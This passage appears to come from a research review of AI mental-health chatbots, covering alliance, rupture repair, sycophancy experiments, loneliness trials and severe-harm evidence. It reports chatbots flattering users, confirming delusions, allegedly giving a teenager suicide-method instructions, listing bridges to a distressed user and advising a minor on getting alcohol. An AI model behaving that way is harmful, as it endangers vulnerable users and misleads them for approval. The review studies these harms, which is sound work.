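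Researchers could check what the alliance questionnaire measures by deliberately giving the chatbot a fault. If a user wants to sleep better and the chatbot keeps steering the conversation to her career, her score for agreement on goals should fall. If it stays high because the chatbot is friendly, the questionnaire is measuring friendliness instead.

### Randomising the alliance

The best evidence would come from randomly varying the alliance and seeing whether symptoms change too. This is difficult with human therapists. Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues (2024), in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, randomly assigned 37 CBT therapists to a waiting list or an eight-week course that used weekly role-plays to practise skills such as responding to a client's resistance. The trained therapists' clients did not rate the alliance more highly afterwards. If anything, their ratings fell while those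 in the waiting-list group rose, though this could be chance, since there were only 64 ratings after the course.

Lindqvist Bagge and colleagues cite two studies in which other training improved the alliance but not clients' results. In a third, clients had fewer symptoms when their therapists' supervisors focused on the alliance. These findings leave it unclear how much a therapist can help clients by working on the alliance alone.

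Software makes it much easier to test whether the alliance causes improvement, because a developer can change how a chatbot behaves with every user at once. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* came close to such a test. Adding a robot to an online course improved the alliance and got people to do more of the course, but it didn't improve their PHQ-9 depression scores. The course lasted only three sessions, and the participants had few symptoms at the start, so this is weak evidence that the alliance doesn't matter.

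A better trial would use four versions of one chatbot, all offering the same exercises in messages of the same length. Two would be warm and personal, and two would be polite but plain. One of each pair would also ask what the user wants to change, explain why an exercise might help and offer another if the user has doubts. This would separate the effect of the bond from the effect of agreement on goals and tasks, which most chatbot studies combine.

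The trial would have to be large. Suppose the warm versions raised alliance ratings by half a standard deviation. If the whole correlation of .28 were causal and applied to software, symptoms would improve by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on the PHQ-9, and the trial would need about 1,600 people to detect that. If the correlation were .15, as in teletherapy, it would need about 5,600. Either benefit would be smaller than the smallest improvement depressed patients can notice, which is 0.24 standard deviations. So even if the alliance does cause improvement, that might not justify much effort to make a competent chatbot more likeable.

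Such a trial would test the design of the chatbot more directly than the alliance itself. The warm versions might help by making people more hopeful, even if the bond did nothing. Goldsmith and colleagues faced the same difficulty with education. But a developer mainly needs to know which version to release, and the trial would show that. If warmth raised the ratings without reducing symptoms, while agreeing on goals and tasks did reduce them, developers trying to raise bond scores would have been working on the wrong part of the alliance.

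## Whether a chatbot can notice and repair a breakdown in the relationship

Even good therapists sometimes cause a rupture, or strain in the alliance. For example, a question may feel like an accusation, or a client may think the homework is pointless. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which trained observers found ruptures in almost every session. Questionnaires detect fewer ruptures than observers do.

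A high bond score is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle a rupture, because people may give high ratings to one that has never disagreed with them.

### Withdrawal, confrontation and repair

In a withdrawal rupture, the client moves away from the therapist or from the work. In a session that Schenk and colleagues transcribed, a 16-year-old with borderline personality disorder tells the therapist that things are "not good". The therapist keeps asking why and mostly gets "I do not know" and long pauses. Eventually the therapist says they seem to be stuck and wonders aloud whether all these questions feel like pressure.

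In a confrontation rupture, the client openly challenges the therapist or the therapy. A man with panic attacks might say that his breathing exercises are useless, and that his therapist would know this if she had ever had a panic attack. Confrontation is unpleasant but easy to notice. Withdrawal is harder to notice because it can look like cooperation. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* points out that a client who feels misunderstood may become more polite and compliant.

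To repair the rupture, the man's therapist first has to notice that something other than the exercises has gone wrong, and stop defending them. She invites him to talk about it by asking how the past week of practice went, and validates his reaction by saying that anyone would be fed up with an exercise that keeps failing. She takes some of the responsibility by admitting that she never checked whether he thought the exercise could help. They then renegotiate the task, perhaps agreeing that he will stay on the bus until the panic passes, without trying to control his breathing. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, count the invitation, the validation and the admission among the core strategies of repair.

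A smaller strain may need only a clearer explanation. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) suggest that clients who generally get on well with other people need little more than that, though nobody has tested their proposal.

A clumsy attempt to repair a breakdown can make it worse. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy*, a review of studies that closely analysed therapy conversations, describes therapists who used phrases such as "yeah of course of course. but…", seeming to give way while holding on to their own view, and reports that the strain grew.

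### Ruptures, repairs and outcomes

*Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) is the first meta-analysis of whether clients with more ruptures, or more intense ones, do worse in therapy. The table shows its result alongside those of two older meta-analyses of repair.

| What researchers compared with outcome | Studies | Clients | Correlation (95% interval) |
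|---|---|---|---|
| Ruptures (Babl and colleagues) | 4 | 301 | −.21 (−.29 to −.13) |
| Repairs, 2011 meta-analysis | 3 | 148 | .24 (.09 to .39) |
| Repairs, 2018 meta-analysis | 11 | 1,314 | .29 (.10 to .47) |

Ruptures account for about 4% of the variance in outcomes. Babl and colleagues found 27 suitable studies, but only four reported how ruptures related to outcome. Two of the four were of people with personality disorders and one was of sex offenders, so the result may not apply to someone who is lonely or stressed.

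The correlation also doesn't show that ruptures do harm, because clients who aren't getting better have more reason to be annoyed with their therapists. In one of the four studies, which included 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, those who had more ruptures in the fifteenth session improved less in their symptoms but more in their social functioning. With so few patients, this result may be due to chance, but some of them may have been learning to say when they were unhappy.

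The evidence on repair has a similar problem. Some researchers inferred repairs from clients' alliance ratings instead of observing them, counting a dip followed by a recovery as a rupture and its repair. A client who had a bad week and then a better one would produce the same pattern, whatever the therapist did. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation was only .13 when researchers looked at early sessions, and .38 when they looked at the whole course of treatment. The larger figure, which Schenk and colleagues find encouraging, may partly reflect improvement that had already happened, as with alliance ratings taken late in treatment.

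Studies that train therapists in repair come closer to an experiment. Boswell and colleagues report that the 2018 meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of such training on clients' outcomes, although an earlier meta-analysis had found one. The training seemed to help more in CBT than in psychodynamic therapy. The overall result could mean that repair does little for symptoms, or that the training didn't change therapists' behavior enough.

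Counting attempts at repair isn't much of a guide either. In Schenk's study of adolescents with borderline personality disorder, patients who dropped out had more ruptures per session than those who stayed, but their therapists tried to repair just as large a share of the ruptures.

### Chatbots that avoid ruptures by agreeing

A chatbot can keep ruptures rare by never challenging anyone. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed one person who felt, after months of use, that the chatbot would validate her whatever she said. Others had given it standing instructions not to flatter them, and one wished it would "fight with me a little bit more". Instructions helped, but people had to keep correcting the chatbot, which is hardest when they are upset.

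Withdrawal is even harder for a chatbot to deal with, because the user can close the app. Therapists can see and hear a client pulling back. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* (Høgenhaug, Kongerslev and Kjaersdam Telléus, 2024) reviewed 17 studies and found that movement, heart rate and voice can all be signs of a rupture. A text chatbot has only the words and their timing. A therapist can also use the next appointment to ask what went wrong. To a developer, a conversation that stops after four messages could mean that the user felt insulted or that she felt better.

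Several recent experiments have tested how it affects people when a chatbot takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 11 models with people, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. These models were of GPT-4o's generation, so current ones may behave differently.

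Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read one reply, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks.

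| Experiment | People | Agreement compared with | What agreement did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | 1,605 | Telling the person they were wrong | Felt more in the right, by 2.1 and 1.6 points out of 7; less willing to make amends, by 1.3 and 1.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | 800 | A chatbot that didn't simply affirm | Felt more in the right, by 1.0; less willing to make amends, by 0.5 |
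| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | 592 | A neutral chatbot | Expected to need more effort to be understood by a friend, relative or partner (0.18 standard deviations) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | 1,364 in four groups | A neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with their social life (0.20 standard deviations) |

The effects in Cheng's experiments shrank but were still clear when people discussed their own conflicts. A friendlier or more machine-like style made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. Making a chatbot sound colder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. In the 2025 preprint, the sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

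Some of the difference probably arose because participants in the imagined disputes heard either that they were right or that they were wrong, so the gap combines the effects of agreement and criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to separate the two by using a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives and took no side. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that agreement alone has less effect than Cheng's figures imply.

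The three-week effect is also modest. Satisfaction with social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. People spent as much time with others as before and felt just as understood by them, and their mood was no worse. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Many real conversations are about things like a bad day at work, where sympathy does no harm.

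People like the sycophantic chatbot, which makes the problem hard to fix. When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. If developers train models on users' ratings, they will tend to reward a chatbot for avoiding the moments when a therapist would risk a rupture.

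### One complaint answered in three ways

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister missed his birthday dinner and that he won't speak to her again. The chatbot asks what might have kept her away. This leads to a small confrontation rupture, in which he says the chatbot is taking her side, like everyone else.

An agreeable chatbot might answer, "You're right, I'm sorry. She let you down, and you deserve people who show up." This removes the strain from the conversation, but it also drops the question of why his sister stayed away. He will probably rate the conversation highly, even though he still doesn't know the answer and the reply has given him some encouragement not to find out.

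A blunt chatbot might answer, "I'm not taking sides. Cutting off your sister over one dinner is an overreaction." That may well be true, but the user has just complained that nobody is on his side, and the reply confirms it. He may argue, or close the app believing that even the chatbot is against him.

A chatbot attempting a repair might answer: "I think my question sounded as if I was defending her. I asked about her reasons before I'd heard how much this hurt, and I can see why that annoyed you. What was the evening like for you?" Here the chatbot acknowledges the strain, accepts some of the blame and invites him to say more, without endorsing his decision about his sister. Once he has described the empty chair, the chatbot can renegotiate the task by asking, "Would it help to work out what you'd want to say to her, even if you never send it?"

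The first and third replies both apologise, so a developer who counted apologies would score them the same, even though only one returns to the difficult subject. A chatbot that apologises and then drops every topic that annoys the user is still being sycophantic. A useful test would check, ten messages later, whether the man had considered his sister's side at all.

### Tests of repair by AI

Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, compared three models with 22 mental health clinicians and trainees. The researchers wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, each containing one or two types of rupture (a breakdown in the relationship) from a manual that therapists use to classify them. The models and the participants identified the type, then proposed a response.

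All three models, ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, matched the official answer on the broad category every time, compared with 73% of the clinicians' answers. This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the task also tested knowledge of the manual. Clinicians who knew the classification better matched it more often (80% against 64%). The clinicians also often wanted to know how the user normally talked, since a short answer from someone who is always brief may mean nothing. In one conversation, all seven clinicians who read it chose withdrawal, but the official answer was confrontation, which may have been wrong.

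The models' repairs were less impressive. The clinicians rated them as only moderately effective and thought they often moved to problem-solving too soon. In 11 of the 21 conversations, Gemini chose to change the task or goal, which is normally the last step of a repair. However, each model had to choose one strategy and write one reply, whereas clinicians could describe several steps. The clinicians also didn't rate each other's repairs, so we don't know whether a human reply would have scored higher.

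In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested repair over a whole session, using GPT-6 Luna to play both an AI counsellor and its clients. Each client had a record of how strained the alliance was, which changed with what the counsellor said. The counsellor couldn't see this record, only the conversation and a form the client had filled in beforehand.

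One of the simulated clients, Marcus, is afraid that staff will ask him to leave the cinema because he goes alone. When the counsellor presses him for his exact thoughts, his answers get shorter. The counsellor points this out and asks how that part of the conversation felt. Marcus says he felt pushed to come up with details. The counsellor admits that it kept asking after he had said it was hard, and asks what would be more comfortable. He says he would like to choose what to talk about and be allowed to be unsure. For the rest of the session, the counsellor works from a rough description of the fear instead of a precise one.

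Across 228 simulated sessions, the chatbot counsellor detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two turns, with very few false alarms. It resolved 55 of the major ruptures. But the simulator counted a rupture as resolved mainly when the counsellor had put the hurt into words and then treated the client differently from how he feared. Chai and colleagues had built the counsellor to follow much the same steps, so the high resolution rate mostly shows that the system worked as designed. They warn against applying the detection rates to real clients, who may hide their feelings better. The simulated client, Marcus, also couldn't close the app, as a real user could.

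Twenty licensed therapists read a sample of the repairs and rated the counsellor's responses a respectable 3.5 out of 5 on average. The study suggests that a current model can carry out a repair over several turns if its designers build the procedure in, but most people who use a general assistant for support don't get such a procedure.

Neither study involved anyone seeking help, and no trial seems to have tested whether repair by an AI improves users' symptoms. A trial could randomly assign people to the same chatbot with or without a repair procedure. It would have to follow up the users who left after a bad conversation, because those are the people a repair is meant to keep. The benefit might be small, judging by the results of training therapists in repair.

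### Forgotten history, refusals and updates

Chatbots can also cause ruptures by forgetting what users have told them. A woman might tell a chatbot in March that her mother has died, only for it to ask in April whether her mother could help with the children. Few therapists would make that mistake. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, followed 26 adults who used Woebot and Wysa for four weeks, and recommend that chatbots refer back to what users have said to maintain continuity. Forgetting may matter less for occasional advice. In Ibrahim's three-week experiment, people with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But they chose their topics from a list, so they may have had little reason to refer back.

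Abrupt safety refusals are harder to judge. Suppose a man tells his companion chatbot that he sometimes hopes he won't wake up, and it replies with a crisis number and says it can't discuss this. The number may be just what he needs, but he took a risk by confiding in the chatbot, and the reply may feel like a rejection. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy* describes Finnish research in which therapists who rebuffed a client's attempt to get empathy raised the tension, sometimes to the point of rupture. A chatbot could give the number, explain why, and keep talking. That would probably feel better, but it isn't necessarily safe. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* cites evidence that models handle ruptures badly when someone is suicidal or psychotic. In those cases, a good repair may be to involve another person quickly.

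An update can change a companion or remove it. One man in a study by Vecchione and colleagues had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o model, he said the change "lobotomized" the companion, which began telling him that they couldn't talk about certain things. He tried to recreate it on another platform and got what he called "a xerox of a Xerox". He was distressed even though he had always known the companion wasn't real. This is a single case, but the study also cites research in which users felt that an updated companion was no longer the one they knew, and reacted with something like grief.

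The new model can do little to repair this kind of rupture, because the company made the decision to replace the old one and the new model may have no information about the old relationship. The company could give notice, explain what will change and keep the old version running for a while. According to Vecchione and colleagues, users typically have no say in an update and no record of what it changed.

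Some updates to a chatbot are worth the disruption they cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its model after users complained that it validated them too much. Users who had come to rely on that validation could have experienced the correction as a rejection. A therapist who realised she had been too agreeable would risk the same reaction, but she could tell her client why she would start disagreeing with him.

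## How often AI support makes people worse, and what prolonged use does

Researchers have identified many ways AI support might harm people, but they don't yet know how often most of these harms happen or how badly they affect people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected 119 papers. The 32 theoretical papers alone mention 22 types of risk and harm, from suicide and psychosis to data mining and the confusion of having too many chatbots to choose from.

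Most of the papers don't have the data to answer that question. Of the 29 that studied chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages, which shows what a chatbot might write but not how it affects the reader. Of another 36 papers on dependence, 19 measured chatbot use and distress at a single point in time. Six of the seven papers on psychosis were theoretical. Diel and colleagues left out papers about benefits and didn't grade the quality of the studies, so their list is a better guide to what worries researchers than to how dangerous chatbots are.

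### Who got worse after one conversation

The clearest count of deterioration comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups and asked them to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People in eight of the groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth talked about hobbies.

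Two to three weeks later, about 6% to 8% of people in each of the nine groups had become reliably more depressed or anxious on two-question versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. The rate was similar in the group that had talked about hobbies. If the researchers had followed only the people who asked for advice, they might have reported that AI advice leaves about one person in 14 worse off.

The trial doesn't show that advice from AI is harmless, though. The comparison group also talked to a chatbot, so we don't know how many people would have got worse without one. If that group was about a ninth of the sample, the trial could have missed a rise in deterioration of about 3 percentage points. A filter also replaced any reply that looked harmful before participants saw it. The researchers later judged 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and without the filter, 22 participants would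 have seen at least one.

Three-quarters of the people who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. People would probably act on some bad advice too, so the filter is an important difference between this trial and ordinary use.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) was an early, optimistic paper on AI companionship, based partly on a seven-day controlled experiment. Longer trials have been less encouraging. In a study by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues varied how people used ChatGPT (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged friendship and what people discussed with it (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*,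 2025).

Two other trials compared a chatbot with a different daily activity. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the other. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest trial, in which people who already used AI lost access to it.

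| Trial | People | What they did | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Used ChatGPT for at least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Very small differences in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Discussed emotional topics for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Discussing politics with the same chatbots | Emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse |
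| UBC News | 296 | Talked to a supportive chatbot daily for 2 weeks | Writing a sentence in a journal, or texting another student | No better than the journal; only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 | Talked to an AI companion daily for 21 days | Word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Gave up AI assistants for 14 days | Giving them up for 1 day | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower |

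In Fang's study, people either typed to ChatGPT or spoke with a version that had a neutral or an expressive voice. They discussed whatever they liked, personal matters such as what they were grateful for, or impersonal ones such as history. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed.

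These comparisons are less reliable than they appear because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for daily time on ChatGPT. The voice versions led people to talk for longer, so the adjustment removes some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole study. There was no comparison group without ChatGPT, so the season could explain both changes.

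Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model to make it act more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Its behavior ranged from cold and formal to joking, expressing feelings and claiming to have had experiences of its own. Making the model friendlier had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health after a month.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference equivalent to about a third of a point on the PHQ-9. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off, and those who discussed politics did slightly better. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. But the simplest reading is that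 a month of emotional conversation neither helped nor harmed the average person.

In the Canadian trial, students who texted a randomly chosen classmate became about 9% less lonely in two weeks, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who talked to the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal. This suggests that a lonely student with nobody to text loses little by talking to a chatbot, but a student who does so instead of texting a classmate misses a chance to become less lonely.

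Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of displacement more directly by blocking more than thirty AI assistants on the computers of regular ChatGPT users. Those who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who went without it for a day. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, though their mood and general wellbeing didn't clearly change.

Most of these people weren't using ChatGPT for emotional support. Work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends or colleagues for help. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, which they might also have gained by giving up another app.

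Everyone in Zhao's trial knew whether they had given up AI, and people who expected to become more sociable may have made more effort. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but by then 34% of the one-day group and 24% of the two-week group were missing from the data. If lonely people in the two-week group were more likely to drop out, the lasting benefit would look larger than it was.

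### Why heavy users fare worse

Many reports that chatbots make people lonely rely on another result from Fang's study. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the study adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. But the researchers didn't choose how long each person talked. Someone whose partner left in the second week would probably have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

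Diel and colleagues describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and suggests that distress often comes before dependence on chatbots. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. Diel and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found a link between loneliness and chatbot use in both directions, so for some people each may increase the other.

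In Zhao's trial, people became less lonely after they stopped using AI, but those who had reported more daily use did not improve more than the rest. If hours of use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from other users in ways that explain the result.

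The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. It reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing about a year later, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. A year is a much more realistic period than four weeks, but only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The analysis corrects for this dropout, but the correction can't rule out that people whose lives were going badly were both more likely to keep their companions and less likely to see friends.

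### Delusions and suicide

The best evidence on severe harm comes from Danish psychiatric records. A team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that most of the apparent harm was worsening delusions, and that there were also possible cases of worsening mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

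That is about 7 in every 10,000 patients, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients, because staff usually learn about chatbot use only if they ask or the patient mentions it. Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, though he thinks part of the rise over time reflects greater staff awareness. We also don't know how many of the patients used chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that researchers have hardly any estimates of such use among psychiatric patients.

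The notes also can't show what would have happened without a chatbot. Diel and colleagues mention evidence that people in a first episode of psychosis often ask search engines about their delusions. Someone already becoming delusional may now ask a chatbot instead. The chatbot might make the delusion worse by agreeing with it, or the chat might only record an illness that was developing anyway.

Individual case reports are more detailed but have the same problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot had confirmed delusional beliefs. The clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several influences on the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but not the main cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an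 established diagnosis. Case reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis, but can't establish that it does.

The most serious allegations come from news reports and lawsuits. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages he sent about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him instructions on a method and offered to help him write a suicide note. In another case, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had appeared to support his belief that she had poisoned him.

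Chat logs from such cases can be strong evidence that a chatbot behaved dangerously. They are much weaker evidence about whether the person would otherwise have survived, and they don't show how common such deaths are. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Among the 61 articles with enough information, 35 reported a suicide and only one drew on police or medical documents. Journalists are more likely to report a death than a milder harm, such as a month of poor sleep, which partly explains the high share of suicides.

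### How chatbots reply in a crisis

Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, so they usually test chatbots with invented messages. In one of the best-known tests, from Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford (2025), the user mentions having just lost a job and asks for a list of tall bridges. A good reply would recognise the possible danger, respond to the distress and leave out the bridges. Morrin and colleagues show an example in which GPT-5, instructed to act as a therapist, provided the list.

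In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues (2026) had two psychotherapists hold scripted conversations about suicide and substance use with an avatar that ran on GPT-4o. Two other psychotherapists rated its replies and found serious problems in seven of the 24 conversations, or 29%. When a user who claimed to be underage asked about getting alcohol for a birthday, the avatar suggested that an adult sister could buy it. With so few conversations, the true rate for these scripts could be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The raters also gave identical scores only 13 times out of 60. Because the researchers chose difficult scenarios, the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

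Newer models have improved on at least some tests. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI tested replies about suicide and self-harm in conversations of up to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. Anthropic published results from its own longer tests that December, but it gave only overall scores, which don't show whether replies got worse as conversations went on. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the results are out of date as a guide to current chatbots.

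A chatbot that passes such a test may still be unsafe over weeks of use. Morrin and colleagues worry about users who gradually lose sleep, stop seeing people and become more certain of a strange belief, although no single reply looks dangerous. They add that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. The effect of a reply also depends on what the user does next, since a user may ignore a bad reply, or may close the app after a perfect one and tell nobody.

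### Evidence for the predicted mechanisms

Therapy research predicts that a kind, constantly available chatbot could harm people in several ways. Dependence is the most studied of these harms and has the strongest evidence. In Kirk's trial, people with a friendlier chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. They apparently came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, as its lead in how engaging people found it shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month.

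Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one. The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", but the harm is a pattern in questionnaire answers, and the friendlier chatbot had no detectable effect on mental health. In the 21-day trial of a companion, word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

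Another prediction was that heavy users would become less confident about coping alone. In a related finding from Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone without AI for longer felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after the trial ended, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference was clear at the end of the two weeks without AI, and the uneven dropout makes the later result less certain.

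Losing a chatbot can seriously harm people who are attached to it. Diel and colleagues cite interviews with 58 users of a companion chatbot called Soulmate, who compared its shutdown to a death. Interviews can't show how common such grief is. A survey found light to moderate dependence in 76% of users, but it can't show this either, because no one has checked scales of this kind against a clinician's judgement.

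**Rumination.** Friends who go over problems together tend to feel closer but may also become more depressed. Similarly, in Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot relied on it more and felt better understood by it than those who discussed politics, but had slightly worse emotional health. However, a comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that their health didn't decline, and the trial didn't measure rumination. Diel and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people who already ruminate are more likely to develop a problem with chatbots.

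The evidence on avoidance is indirect. Among the 3,843 adolescents, a wish to escape helped explain why distressed teenagers later became dependent on AI. That fits the prediction, as does the increase in social contact when Zhao's participants gave up AI. But most of those participants had been using AI for work, not to avoid something they feared. A direct test would count how often people with social anxiety turn down invitations or eat lunch alone, and none of these trials did that.

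Researchers have hardly studied whether chatbots reinforce reassurance-seeking in people with OCD. Vecchione and colleagues cite a theoretical paper arguing that chatbots may do this. Morrin and colleagues describe a system that tests chatbots with simulated users, including some with OCD, but its conversations last at most ten turns and simulated users have no symptoms that could get worse.

Interviews by Vecchione and colleagues suggest that a lack of care can lead people to use chatbots. Several interviewees had stopped therapy because they couldn't afford it, and one found even a reduced rate too expensive. The chatbot wasn't keeping them from a therapist they could otherwise have seen. A chatbot might still delay care for someone who can afford a doctor but feels well enough after each conversation to put off the appointment. To find out, researchers would need to compare how long similar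 people with and without chatbots take to seek treatment.

### What one case in a thousand would mean

Diel and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. This is an estimate of how many users are distressed, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Some may use it because they are already distressed, as most people who call a suicide helpline are.

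Pew estimates that 10% of American adults, or slightly more than 25 million people, use AI for emotional support. If it made one in a thousand of 25 million users clearly worse over three months, it would harm 25,000 people. A trial with 500 chatbot users would probably include none of them.

Suppose that 6% of the same people, or 1.5 million, would have got worse over those three months without AI. The extra 25,000 cases would raise the total to 1,525,000, or 6.1%. If AI support instead protected one person in a thousand, the total would fall to 1,475,000, or 5.9%. In both cases, journalists and doctors would find well over a million people who got worse while using a chatbot. A trial would need about 890,000 people in each group to distinguish 6.1% from 6% reliably.

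## How clinical outcome measures could evaluate support and companion models

No affordable trial could detect a harm that affects one user in a thousand. Trials could detect more common harms, but only if researchers looked for them, and few have. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 studies, found little systematic monitoring of adverse events. Therapy researchers already have questionnaires that cover most of the necessary questions, although they wrote them for patients in treatment.

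### What each measure would show

| Measure | What it would show about a model | What to change for people who aren't patients |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms: PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Whether users become less depressed or anxious | Look mainly for worsening, because many users have few symptoms to lose |
| Functioning: Work and Social Adjustment Scale | Whether users manage better at work, at home and with other people | Drop the assumption that the user has a "problem" |
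| Loneliness: UCLA Loneliness Scale | Whether users feel less alone | Ask about people and the chatbot separately |
| Alliance: Working Alliance Inventory | Whether users think the chatbot is helping them towards something they want | Leave out goals and tasks if the user has none |
| Unwanted effects: Negative Effects Questionnaire | Which bad experiences users have, and what they blame for them | Replace references to treatment and add harms specific to chatbots |
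| Dependence | Whether users can cope without the chatbot | Separate frequent use from loss of control |
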